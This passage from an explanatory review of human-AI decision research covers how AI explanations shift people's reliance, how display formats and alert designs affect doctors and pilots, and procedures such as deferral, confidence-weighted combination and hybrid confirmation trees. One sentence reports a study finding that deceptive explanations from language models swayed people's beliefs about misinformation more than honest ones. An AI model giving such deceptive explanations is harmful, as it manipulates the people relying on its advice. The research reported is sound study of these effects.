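A plain explanation was enough to raise reliance, which tapered off when the wording was extreme. The researchers had expected reliance to keep rising as the wording became more persuasive. The extreme explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off. They also slowed people down, even though timing began only after the whole explanation had appeared.

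These results fit the idea that people treat the presence of a reason as a sign of quality, and go against a simple version of the persuasion argument, in which stronger rhetoric produces more deference. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) found a similar pattern with language models standing in for human judges. Their confidence rose when a forecast came with an explanation, and also when it came with a control text that had no useful content. In another task, accuracy fell from 30% to 15% with an explanation, possibly because the text hid the forecasting model's failure. Because the study didn't test people, it can only suggest what they might do.

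In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the extra reliance did not raise accuracy, even though the AI was usually right. Each question had only two possible answers, so the right answers gained by accepting more correct advice must have been roughly cancelled out by those lost by accepting more incorrect advice. An analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance found that reliance rose at least as much on wrong predictions as on right ones. They interpret this as a loss of discernment.

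It could also be a pure change in response bias, since people who already accept most correct advice have little room to accept more of it. Suppose someone follows 90% of correct predictions and 60% of incorrect ones. If an explanation lowers their threshold for following advice by 0.3 standard deviations without changing their discrimination (*d′*), they will follow 94% of the correct predictions and 71% of the incorrect ones. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 23, but with an AI that is right 70% of the time, their accuracy hardly changes. So the experiment gives reasonable evidence that explanations failed to inform people and weaker evidence that they made people worse judges.

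Other research shows that explanations don't always increase agreement. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Martens and colleagues (2025), who turned lists of influential features into stories. People who read the stories understood the AI model much better than people who saw the lists, but they agreed with its decisions no more often. However, the experiment compared two kinds of explanation, and perhaps the lists had already persuaded people as much as the stories could. Marusich and colleagues also cite Danry and colleagues (2025), who found that deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

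### Reasons for a mistaken override

An explanation can also persuade someone to reject advice. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes a study by Maria De-Arteaga, Jakob Schoeffer and Niklas Kühl in which an AI system read biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants saw which words had influenced the prediction and could override it. Some explanations highlighted words about the job, such as "research" or "schools", and others highlighted gendered words, such as "he" or "she".

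Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI's advice about a biography when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. But these overrides were no more accurate than the ones they made after seeing job-related words.

The participants had reason to be suspicious, because an AI system that uses gender to guess someone's job may be unfair, and an employer should want to know about it. But the highlighted word doesn't show whether a particular prediction is wrong. If the system calls a woman a teacher partly because of the word "she", she may still be a teacher, and changing the answer to "professor" would then add a mistake. An explanation that highlights only "research" can also make a wrong or biased prediction look fair.

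People can also make this kind of mistake because they are confident in their own understanding. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large multinational fashion company, where employees decided how many products to send to each shop. The employees received recommendations from one of two algorithms that performed about equally well. One was *interpretable*, meaning that people could follow how it reached its results, and the other was not.

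When employees felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted more recommendations from the algorithm they couldn't interpret than from the one they could, and they performed better with it. The researchers interviewed 14 employees in 31 sessions to find out why. They concluded that people who could follow the interpretable algorithm's reasoning often overestimated how well they understood it, and so rejected its recommendations. They call this *overconfident troubleshooting*.

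For example, an employee might see that an algorithm recommends ordering few coats for a shop because recent sales were low. The employee remembers that bad weather kept customers away and orders more. If the algorithm had already allowed for the weather, the order now corrects for it twice. The employee might have accepted the recommendation if it had come without an explanation.

The interviews also suggest that employees who were unsure may have trusted the uninterpretable algorithm because respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. A company that withheld explanations without involving such colleagues might not see the same benefit. The experiment also does not show that hiding reasons is safe in general, because accepting more advice helped only as long as the algorithm's recommendations were better than the employees' changes to them.

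Explanations lowered acceptance in both studies, so it is too narrow to say that explanations persuade people to agree. People respond to whether they find a reason acceptable, and they can accept or object to a reason whether the advice is right or wrong.

### Choosing not to look

In the studies so far, participants were shown the explanation. In ordinary software, people often have to click to see one, and may prefer not to. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) studied this choice with a simulated lending decision. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes the design. Chan asked 2,512 people to review pairs of requests for $10,000 loans from unemployed borrowers who needed money for living expenses. An AI system rated one borrower in each pair at less than a 10% risk of default and the other at more than 90%.

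Participants saw each borrower's details, including income, race and gender. They could follow the AI's recommendation about which loan to fund, or override it and approve both. Before deciding, they could look at an explanation of the AI's prediction. When explanations showed that the AI had penalised borrowers for being female or non-White, people were more likely to override it, even though its recommendation was more profitable.

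Chan paid some randomly chosen participants a bonus that depended on whether the borrower repaid. They still wanted the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. The avoidance faded when Chan described the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details, so effort or lack of interest can't fully explain it. Chan interprets the avoidance as *wilful ignorance*. People who learn that a prediction depends partly on race must either give up some of the expected bonus or knowingly profit from discrimination. Not looking at the explanation lets them follow the recommendation without facing that choice.

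Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit of a right answer. Chan's experiment adds another deterrent, the discomfort of what people might learn, which clearer writing can't reduce. A short, plain explanation of an uncomfortable fact may be even easier to avoid than a long one, because the reader can guess what it will reveal.

A second experiment by Chan gives some support to the view that explanations inform. The explanations complemented information that participants already had, and seeing them improved decisions. But participants undervalued them because they failed to think through how they would use each possible explanation. For example, a lender might know that an applicant has just found a job. The lender should then discount a prediction of default that is based on the applicant being unemployed, but take it more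 seriously if it is based on missed payments. The prediction is the same in both cases, so the lender needs the explanation to combine it correctly with what they know.

Explanations can inform people this way without proving the answer. This also addresses the double counting that misled the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, since a person who knows which evidence the machine used can avoid counting it again. But it works only if the explanation is faithful to what the machine did. A plausible story that a language model writes afterwards could lead the lender to discount the wrong thing.

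### Reasons with nothing to check them against

Defenders of explanations can fairly reply to much of this evidence that most of these explanations gave people no way to check the AI's answer. Under the verifiability theory, such explanations were unlikely to help. When GPT-4o wrote that a student would pass because of regular study and few absences, it was repeating facts from a table already on the screen. Participants could confirm those facts and still not know whether the student had passed.

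The same is true of the loans, the shop deliveries and the competition proposals. Repayment and sales had not happened yet, and the quality of a proposal was a matter of judgement.

This reply is harder to defend for the LSAT questions. Each has one correct answer that a careful reader can establish by logic, and the explanations were clear arguments written by a person who knew that answer. Explanations still made people more likely to answer incorrectly when the AI was wrong. The defenders can point out that each argument supported one option and left out the case against the other three. To reject a bad argument for a wrong option, participants still had to do most of the reasoning that the question required.

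That reply preserves the theory but concedes a lot. Organisations often want advice on decisions whose right answer nobody can check at the time, such as whom to hire or which project to fund. A written rationale is easy to add to such advice, and readers may not notice that it gives them nothing to verify. Medicine has such cases too. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study of skin images, with physicians and lay people, in which explanations sometimes seemed to do more harm than good.

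Many rationales also combine claims a person can check with a conclusion they can't. GPT-4 might recommend rejecting a health proposal for lacking a plan to reach rural patients. An evaluator can check for one in a few minutes, and finding it would be a strong reason to doubt the recommendation. If there is no plan, the evaluator has confirmed the stated reason but still has to judge whether the gap is serious enough to reject the proposal.

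## The case for changing how advice is presented

An explanation gives the gatekeeper more to read and judge. Specialists in human factors, who study how people work with machines, and developers of clinical decision support systems, which advise doctors about individual patients, have concentrated instead on how advice is presented. They argue that its format, its timing and what the person must do in reply can matter as much as the reasons behind it. Much of their evidence is older than today's AI, and some of it involves no machine advice at all.

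### The same results in four displays

Elting, Martin and colleagues (1999), in *Influence of data display formats on physician investigators' decisions*, showed 34 doctors at a Texas cancer centre early results from what they said were four unrelated clinical trials. For each trial, the doctors chose whether to stop for an unplanned statistical analysis or enrol more patients. The four sets of results were identical except for which treatment was ahead. One treatment had worked for 88% of patients and the other for 62%, so stopping was the right choice every time.

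| Display | Doctors who chose to stop | Average time | Doctors who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One icon per patient | 82% | 37 seconds | 0 |
| Table | 68% | 35 seconds | 21 |
| Pie chart | 56% | 36 seconds | 5 |
| Stacked bar graph | 56% | 34 seconds | 8 |

(The paper's abstract gives 43% for the bar graph, but 56% fits its other figures.)

No doctor remarked that the data were the same, and six volunteered that the trials differed too much for comparing the displays to be meaningful. The wording of the table mattered more than the choice between a table and icons. When the table listed failure rates, 93% of the doctors who saw it stopped the trial, compared with 47% when it listed success rates. This may be because the failure rates differed by a factor of more than three (38% and 12%), while the success rates differed by a factor of less than one and a half (88% and 62%).

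The icon display was better and took almost no extra time, but none of the doctors wanted it and eight were openly contemptuous of it, so a hospital that let its doctors choose would have bought the table instead.

Because stopping was always correct, the experiment can't show whether icons helped the doctors judge the evidence or only made any difference look alarming. In the second case, icons would also lead doctors to stop trials over differences due to chance, a danger Elting and colleagues acknowledge.

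### Describing the problem or prescribing the action

Cockpit researchers have tested two ways of presenting advice that was sometimes wrong. Ice on an aircraft can cause the wing or the tail to stall, or suddenly lose lift. Pilots normally recover from a wing stall by pushing the nose down, but this can make a tail stall worse, so they need to know where the ice is. A *status display* shows where it is and leaves the response to the pilot. A *command display* shows the pilot what to do, which saves a step when there is little time.

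Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, assigned nine pilots to each kind of display and nine to no display, and each pilot flew 20 simulated landing approaches. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) gives more details of the experiment. The simulator reproduced symptoms of icing such as shaking controls, and the displayed information was accurate 70% of the time. Pilots stalled in 30% of cases without a display, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information.

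If those rates apply across all the approaches with ice, the displays did more harm than good overall:

$$0.70 \times 18\% + 0.30 \times 89\% \approx 39\%$$

That is 9 points worse than flying without help. At the same stall rates, the information would have to be right about 83% of the time for pilots to do as well as they did without it. Pilots might treat a more reliable system differently. The figures are also rough, because each group had nine people.

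The stall rates combine the two displays, but inaccurate information did more harm when it was presented as a command, and when the pilot was unfamiliar with the type of icing. Sarter and Schroeder therefore prefer status displays in high-risk work unless the system is perfectly reliable. Status displays reduced over-reliance but didn't prevent it, since pilots who had them still did worse than unaided pilots when the information was wrong. Status displays probably did less harm than commands because a pilot who has to work out the response has another chance to notice that the diagnosis doesn't fit how the aircraft feels.

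Bragg and colleagues would still use a command for an emergency such as a stall, where a late response may be as bad as a wrong one. They favour a status display when a mistake would be very serious or the pilot has more time. By the same reasoning, an AI system in a hospital might show a doctor "probable bleed, left side" when there is time to think, and "call the surgeon" when there isn't.

Presenting status reports graphically can also improve decisions. In an online experiment with 230 pilots, *Pilot information requirements for improved in-flight icing decisions* found that every graphical display tested led to better route choices than the existing text reports.

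### What worked in clinical trials

Doctors seem to respond better to decision support systems that recommend an action, such as starting a beta blocker, than to systems that only report the patient's risk of heart disease. *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas, 2005) reviewed 70 studies involving about 6,000 clinicians. The success rate was 35 percentage points higher for systems that recommended an action (95% confidence interval 8 to 58).

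This conflicts with the cockpit result less than it might seem. Many of these systems reminded doctors about standard care, such as an overdue blood test. A doctor who has forgotten the test can accept the reminder without giving up a diagnosis. The trials also measured whether practice improved overall, so harm in the few cases where the advice was wrong could have gone unnoticed.

In the studies that compared versions of the same advice, stronger wording and added references to the supporting research made little difference. Delivery mattered a great deal, with 75% of systems succeeding when they gave advice automatically, compared with none when clinicians had to look for it. The emergency doctors described earlier, who gradually stopped opening their AI system, would fit this pattern.

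A larger review, *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013), confirmed only part of this. It analysed 162 randomised trials, and the systems improved care or patients' health in 58% of them.

| Feature of the system | Kawamoto and colleagues | Roshanov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice automatically | Strongest predictor of success | No significant link |
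| Works inside electronic records or ordering software | More success (by 37 points) | Less success (odds ratio 0.37) |
| Requests or requires a reason for not following advice | More success (by 41 points) | More success (odds ratio 11.23) |

Roshanov and colleagues think the earlier analysis tested too many features for the number of trials it had. They suggest that advice inside electronic records fails because it competes with so many other alerts. By some estimates, doctors override up to 96% of those alerts, mostly because they are irrelevant, trivial or repeated. Overriding nearly every alert can be a reasonable habit in such a system, but a doctor with that habit will also dismiss the rare alert that matters.

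Both reviews found that systems succeeded more often when doctors had to give a reason for rejecting the advice. Taken literally, the odds ratio of 11.23 means this requirement would raise a system's chance of success from the average 58% to about 94%. But the confidence interval runs from 1.98 to 63.72, which corresponds to a chance of anywhere from 73% to 99%. The trials also compared each system with usual care, not with the same system without that requirement, so the systems that required reasons may have been better in other ways.

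The standard for success was also low, since any statistically significant improvement counted, however small. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* (2025) cites an analysis of 122 studies in which decision support raised the proportion of patients receiving the desired care by only 5.8%.

### Asking the doctor for an explanation

Requiring a reason for overrides makes people explain why they rejected the AI's advice. The system doesn't have to explain its advice, as it would under the usual proposal for explainable AI.

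Part of the effect probably comes from the effort of writing a justification. Suppose a doctor must choose between two diagnoses, a right answer is worth 100 units to them, and the effort of justifying an override is equivalent to losing 20 units. If $q$ is the doctor's confidence in their own answer, overriding is worth $100q - 20$ and accepting the advice is worth $100(1-q)$. The doctor will override only when $q$ is above 60%, compared with 50% without the requirement.

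Requiring a written reason therefore removes the least confident overrides. That could help people like the hesitant doctors in the head-CT trial, but it would do little for the overconfident fact-checkers, who would readily write a sentence to defend a wrong answer. It also discourages hesitant overrides that are right, so its direct effect is to shift response bias, reducing under-reliance and increasing over-reliance. Discrimination improves only if trying to write a reason makes people notice that they don't have a good one.

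Roshanov and colleagues warn that requiring doctors to give reasons for overriding advice becomes dangerous when doctors accept the advice just to avoid explaining themselves. They describe a trial of an alert about prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic, a combination that can cause bleeding. To override the alert on screen, a doctor had to enter one specific type of pneumonia as the reason and confirm that the patient still had it. Otherwise the doctor had to contact a pharmacist.

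Doctors abandoned the order 57% of the time when they saw the alert, compared with 13% when a pharmacist phoned them with the same warning. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had led to inappropriate delays in treatment for four patients. The alert accepted only one medical reason for overriding it on screen, so doctors with a different good reason had to make a call. A free-text box would have made the alert easier to override, whether or not the doctor had a good reason.

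### Answering before the advice appears

A designer can also have people give their own answer before they see the AI's. People who see the AI's answer first may *anchor* on it, meaning that they start from it when judging the case and look less carefully for evidence against it.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested different ways of presenting AI advice with 199 people making decisions about nutrition. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, some had to request it, and others had to wait for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation straight away. Participants least liked the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Because the main result pools several designs, it doesn't show how much answering first contributed.

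Answering first could easily make under-reliance worse. In the pooled data discussed earlier, people who had already given a wrong answer were much less likely to choose the correct one than people judging the same cases afresh. (An experiment on skin disease also found that the order matters.)

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested showing advice only when it is needed. Their 86 participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right about 92.5% of the pairs. In one condition, people saw its prediction with the photographs. In another, they answered first, saw the prediction only if it contradicted them, and then gave a final answer. The German mammography alerts are similar to this second condition.

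| Share of all trials | Prediction shown at once | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person finally wrong | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| AI wrong, person saw its prediction and agreed | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| AI wrong, person had already made the same mistake and saw no prediction | – | 1.9% |
| Person finally right | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Both sets of final answers were more accurate than the answers people gave without AI, but the difference between the two sets (92.3% and 93.2%) could be due to chance.

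Answering first reduced under-reliance from 5.6% of trials to 4.0%. Its effect on over-reliance is less clear. The rate fell from 2.1% to 0.9%, but the 2.1% includes mistakes people would have made anyway, and the 0.9% excludes them. The share of all trials where both the AI and the person were wrong rose from 2.1% to 2.8%. Participants did significantly better with the answer-first design when the AI was right and significantly worse when it was wrong.

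The paper's abstract instead concludes that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance "at the cost of underreliance". That conclusion depends partly on which trials are counted. In the answer-first condition, people saw the AI's prediction only when it differed from their own answer, so they followed a smaller share of the predictions they saw. If we also count the trials where their first answer matched the AI's, their final answers agreed with the AI more often than in the other condition.

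When the AI contradicted them, these participants adopted 59% of its correct predictions and 16% of its incorrect ones. That gives a *d′* of about 1.2, compared with roughly 0.4 for the typical gatekeeper in the pooled data. A second look may settle a question about two faces more often than one about a film review or a criminal record. The AI was also much more accurate than most in the pooled datasets. Still, people who have already given an answer evidently don't always cling to it.

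People had to answer twice in only about 15% of trials. The larger drawback is the time they spent examining every pair themselves before getting any help. Kokje and colleagues suggest delaying advice for high-risk work such as passport control and showing it at once where speed matters more. They add that under-reliance is the bigger worry when the machine far outperforms people, as it often does in face matching. Passport control may be such a case, which complicates their suggestion to delay advice there.

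### Advice on request

Letting people decide when to see advice interrupts them less. In another of these experiments, 80 participants could press a key to see the AI's prediction, and did so in 27% of trials. They tended to follow the predictions they asked for, whether right or wrong. Overall, they were about as accurate as when predictions appeared automatically, but they were slightly less accurate in trials where the AI was right.

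People who ask for advice only when they feel unsure won't ask for it when they are confident but mistaken. Experiments that count only the cases where advice was shown will miss those errors. The clinical systems that doctors had to seek out may have failed because doctors who were wrong but confident didn't consult them.

People used extra detail differently from the AI's verdict. Kokje and colleagues gave 77 participants the verdict on every pair of faces and, in some trials, let them request a *similarity rating*, the AI's calculation of how alike the two faces were, as a percentage. Participants requested it in 13% of trials and then followed the AI less often. When the AI was right, they did worse in those trials than when the rating appeared automatically. The researchers infer that people ask for a verdict when they can't decide and for a rating when they already doubt the verdict,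 though the rating didn't resolve those doubts.

In an object-classification experiment by Papenkordt (2024), explanations on request made people rely on the AI more, which reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance. A percentage doesn't explain the verdict, which may be why it didn't persuade doubtful people.

### A percentage next to the verdict

Ratings that appear automatically seem to make people more trusting. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) gave 75 people the same face-matching task, with a similarity rating beside the AI's verdict in half the trials. The rating raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points and made people more certain of their answers. All the gain came from trials where the AI was right. When it was wrong, people did slightly worse with the rating, though that could be chance.

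The rating could have helped participants spot the AI's mistakes. The AI called any pair rated above 60% a match, and most of its mistakes were close to that threshold. Someone who knew this could have trusted a rating of 90% and looked harder at one of 62%. Participants apparently didn't use the rating that way, and without outcome feedback they had little chance to learn how. Showing "too close to call" might have worked better than showing the bare number, but this would need to be tested.

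In another experiment, the same researchers told 94 people that the AI was 95% accurate, that it was 70% accurate, or nothing about its accuracy. The AI was actually right about 93% of the time in every condition. People were most accurate when they were told nothing, although the three conditions did not differ significantly. Understating the AI's accuracy by more than 20 points made little difference to how well people did.

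Being able to choose the format of advice may itself help, apart from what the explanation contains. Hood (2023) reports in *The Devil You Don't Know*, a US National Intelligence University monograph, that experienced professionals were more accurate when they could choose how detailed the AI's explanations were, whichever level they chose. They also disliked the AI less.

Hood also found that people who considered themselves non-experts accepted more recommendations when the format changed each time. Changing the format gave them no new information about whether the advice was right, so higher acceptance after a redesign does not prove that the new display works.

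### Coloured alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic network described earlier, combined several of these ideas in a tool called AI Consult. It used a language model to review the clinician's notes and decisions during a visit, so clinicians didn't have to remember to ask for advice. The tool showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a possible concern that the clinician could choose to read, and red for a more serious one that the clinician had to view before continuing. The clinician still made the final decision.

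Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors reviewed the records of some visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

In the same study, among clinicians who saw the alerts, the share of visits that ended with a red warning still in place fell from more than a third to about a fifth as Penda introduced the tool. The drop can't be attributed to the colours alone, because Penda also actively encouraged clinicians to use the tool. That kind of institutional support may matter as much as anything on the screen, but Roshanov and colleagues could not measure it in their review.

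Fewer unaddressed warnings suggest less under-reliance, and the drop in errors suggests that much of the advice was worth taking. The study gives less insight into over-reliance, because a clinician can clear a red warning by correcting a mistake, adding a missing detail to the notes or abandoning a sound plan, and all three lower the rate of unaddressed warnings. Only red warnings interrupted clinicians, so the time they lost also depended on how often the tool used them. If it marked too many visits red, clinicians would have good reason to start clicking past the warnings, as doctors already do with most alerts in electronic records.

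## The case for changing who decides

Even with better explanations and displays, the gatekeeper still has to judge whether the advice is right. If people are bad at that, a better machine won't help much either, as the earlier worked example showed. Some researchers conclude that organisations should change the procedure so that whether good advice is used no longer depends on one person accepting it.

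### Clinical judgement and statistical formulas

This argument is much older than today's AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making predictions about people, such as whether a patient will recover. In the clinical method an expert considers the facts and forms a judgement, while in the statistical method a fixed formula combines them. About 20 studies had compared the two by then, and the formula did at least as well as the expert in every one, although many of the formulas were far from the best possible.

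Later studies mostly agreed. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, where he reports that no more than 5% of the 136 studies in a meta-analysis favoured the clinicians. In many of the others, the formula and the clinicians were close to tied, but a formula that ties with an expert is still far cheaper to use.

*Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes an experiment that closely resembles the gatekeeping problem. Judges, some of them experts, used personality-test results to tell patients with psychosis from patients with neurosis. They could see a simple formula's answer for each patient, knew how accurate the formula was, and were free to use or ignore it. Most became somewhat more accurate, but all would have done better by always following the formula.

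People still had a role in many of these comparisons, because some formulas used impressions that clinical staff had recorded. Someone can be a useful observer and still be worse than a formula at weighing what they observed. The procedures researchers now propose mostly keep people's observations but change how much power one person has over the result.

### Leaving the machine its reliable cases

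One option is *deferral*, in which the machine decides the cases where it is reliable and passes the rest to people. In the simplest version, the machine's answer takes effect if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise a person decides. In *learning to defer*, the machine also uses past cases to learn where people do better than it does. It can then keep a hard case if people are even more likely to get it wrong.

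Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out a deferral rule for the overconfident fact-checkers described earlier. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. They could search the web, and they saw GPT-4o's estimate, made without web search, of the probability that each statement was true. They earned 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance of winning $20.

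The researchers had adjusted the estimates so that, for example, 81% of the statements rated at 81% were true. They therefore already knew how accurate GPT-4o was at each level of confidence, and the experiment only had to measure how accurate people were when they saw the estimate.

| GPT-4o's estimate that the statement is true | GPT-4o alone is right | A person who sees the estimate is right | Better decider |
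|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | GPT-4o |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | GPT-4o |

People did better than GPT-4o only when the estimate was between 33% and 69%, so the best rule was to give people those statements and let GPT-4o decide the others. The second stage compared this rule with several alternatives, using about 2,000 new participants.

| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
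| People decide everything without advice | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see GPT-4o's estimate | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o decides everything | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o decides when confident, and people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o decides when confident, and people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Deferral scored 2.6 points higher than ordinary advice. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people would have gained about as much, 2.2 points, by combining the evidence perfectly. Deferral also cut the average human time per statement from 45 seconds to 20. In the cases that people decided, seeing GPT-4o's estimate added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and GPT-4o.

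If people had to make every decision, a signal with only three levels worked as well as the exact estimate (72.5% against 72.3%).

The drawback of deferral is that nobody checks the machine's confident mistakes. When GPT-4o's confidence in its answer is 81%, it decides alone and is wrong about one time in five. That is acceptable if the aim is to get as many statements right as possible, because people would have made slightly more mistakes on those statements. But an organisation may want a much stricter threshold if a single mistake can kill someone. The organisation also has to test the machine's confidence against known answers and repeat the test when the cases change, because a machine that has become overconfident will keep cases that it should pass to a person.

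As AI improves, deferral passes fewer decisions to people. In an August 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues estimated results for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, a leading model in mid-2026. Sol alone was right about 86.4% of the time. The best rule would still pass 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, but this would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. If people made every decision with Sol's advice, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

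Those estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's advice as they responded to GPT-4o's in 2024, but people might trust a newer model more. The answer key was also wrong or ambiguous for 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes by Sol that the researchers checked.

### Combining the two judgements by formula

Deferral uses either the person's judgement or the machine's, whereas a statistical combination uses both. The person and the machine separately give an answer and a confidence level for each case. A formula then calculates which answer is most probable, based on how often the person and the machine have each been right at those confidence levels in the past.

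Suppose a doctor judges a lesion to be cancerous and a machine classifies it as non-cancerous. Before either judgment, the lesion is equally likely to be cancerous or not, and the doctor's and machine's errors are independent. At this level of confidence, the machine is right 85% of the time, or odds of about 5.7 to 1.

| Doctor's confidence | How often the doctor is right when this confident | Combined result |
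|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) | 79% chance of no cancer |
| High | 95% (odds of 19 to 1) | 77% chance of cancer |

The formula divides the larger odds by the smaller, so when the doctor and the machine disagree, the doctor's answer prevails only if the doctor is confident. Without the confidence ratings, the formula could use only their overall accuracy, which is 70% for the doctor and 85% for the machine. The result would always be the machine's answer, so the doctor's judgement would add nothing.

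*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) tested a more elaborate version that doesn't assume independent errors. The researchers asked 145 people to sort distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks gave a probability for each category. The researchers used pictures with known answers to estimate how accurate the people and the networks were, which mistakes each tended to make, and how closely their confidence matched. They then used the formula to classify new pictures.

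Confidence ratings mattered most when the task was hard. On the most distorted pictures, the full formula was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% for a version that used only the two answers and ignored confidence and each party's typical mistakes. On the least distorted pictures, the gap was much smaller (93.3% against 89.5%).

The formula also worked well because people and machines found different pictures hard. A person's judgements had a correlation of about 0.4 with a machine's and about 0.7 with another person's. A person can therefore gain more from a slightly less accurate machine than from another person of equal skill. But Steyvers and colleagues found that a mixed pair beat both two people and two machines only when the person and the machine were about equally accurate. This comparison differs from a test of synergy because it measures the mixed pair against other pairs,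 not against the machine alone.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) gives similar conditions for combining people with language models. Each party must be more accurate when it is more confident, and the two must make different mistakes.

Overconfidence does less damage when a formula makes the final decision than when a person does so after receiving advice. In the fact-checking experiment, 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true. A person who is that sure and has the final say will refuse any correction, but a formula can learn to treat "definitely false" as a 71% chance that the statement is false. This stops working if people exaggerate their confidence on purpose. A doctor who wants to win every disagreement can claim to be certain every time, and the confidence ratings then carry no information.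 Agarwal and colleagues cite this risk as one reason to study systems that don't ask people for their judgements first.

They also found that the best statistical combination of people's answers and GPT-4o's estimates reached 75.3% in their task, only 0.4 points more than deferral, and it required people to judge every statement.

In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar suggest also using a statistical combination as a test, by comparing it with the decisions of people who receive advice. If the formula beats the machine and the advised people don't, the people had useful information but didn't use it well. If the formula can't beat the machine either, better use of advice wouldn't have helped. They add that a formula doesn't solve the problem when a person has to make the final decision.

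Experiments by Tejeda and colleagues (2022) provide evidence against the premise that people can't judge advice. People made many decisions about when to rely on an AI system, and their strategy was close to the best possible. They took account of their own confidence, the system's confidence and its overall accuracy. Changing who decides would have gained little in those experiments.

### A second person to settle disagreements

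In a *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and a machine first judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides the case. This method doesn't require confidence ratings or a record of past accuracy.

With only two possible answers, the machine's answer stands unless two people independently reject it. One person can no longer block correct advice, but every final decision still matches at least one person's judgement.

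Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, give a formula for its accuracy. If both people are right with probability $p_H$, the machine is right with probability $p_{AI}$ and all three err independently, the accuracy is

$$p_H\,p_{AI} \;+\; p_H(1-p_{AI})\,p_H \;+\; (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,p_H$$

For people who are right 70% of the time and a machine that is right 85% of the time, this gives

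$$0.595 + 0.0735 + 0.1785 = 0.847$$

The procedure calls the second person in 36% of cases. It scores eight points higher than the typical gatekeeper with AI advice (0.766) but only matches the machine alone.

The reason it doesn't do better is that it overrules the machine only when two people agree. Two people who are each right 70% of the time agree on the right answer in 49% of cases and on the wrong one in 9%. When they agree, they are right 84.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the machine, so overruling it prevents about as many errors as it causes. More accurate people would do better:

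| Each person alone | One person with AI advice | Hybrid confirmation tree | Second person needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 66.4% | 72.3% | 46.5% of cases |
| 70% | 76.6% | 84.7% | 36% of cases |
| 90% | 90.2% | 96.3% | 22% of cases |

The two people needn't be equally accurate. If the first is right 55% of the time and the second, an expert, 90%, accuracy rises from 72.3% to 88.6%, which is better than the machine alone. The expert still sees fewer than half of the cases.

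Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice in the ten datasets described earlier. The procedure did better in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The weakest third of people gained most, by 8 points on average, compared with 1.9 for the strongest third. Weak performers scored 17 points higher than with AI advice when a strong performer settled the disagreements, but about 1 point lower when another weak performer did. The researchers suggest keeping senior staff for the disputed cases.

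The gain requires extra labour, because the procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases (the lowest figure in the paper's own table is 20%). Comparing it with advice to a single person therefore isn't quite fair, but it does look efficient compared with other ways of using several people. In six datasets, four of them on the same tasks as the ten, Berger and colleagues found that it beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

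In both studies, the researchers simulated this procedure by pairing judgements that people had already made alone, so nobody worked under it. A real second reader might know that the case was in dispute. That could make them more careful, but it could also lead them to guess which answer came from the machine, and then the earlier problems with accepting advice would return.

### Explained advice as the rival

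Four of the datasets also included explanations, in 16 versions. Berger and colleagues report that the hybrid confirmation tree did better in 11 of these comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three.

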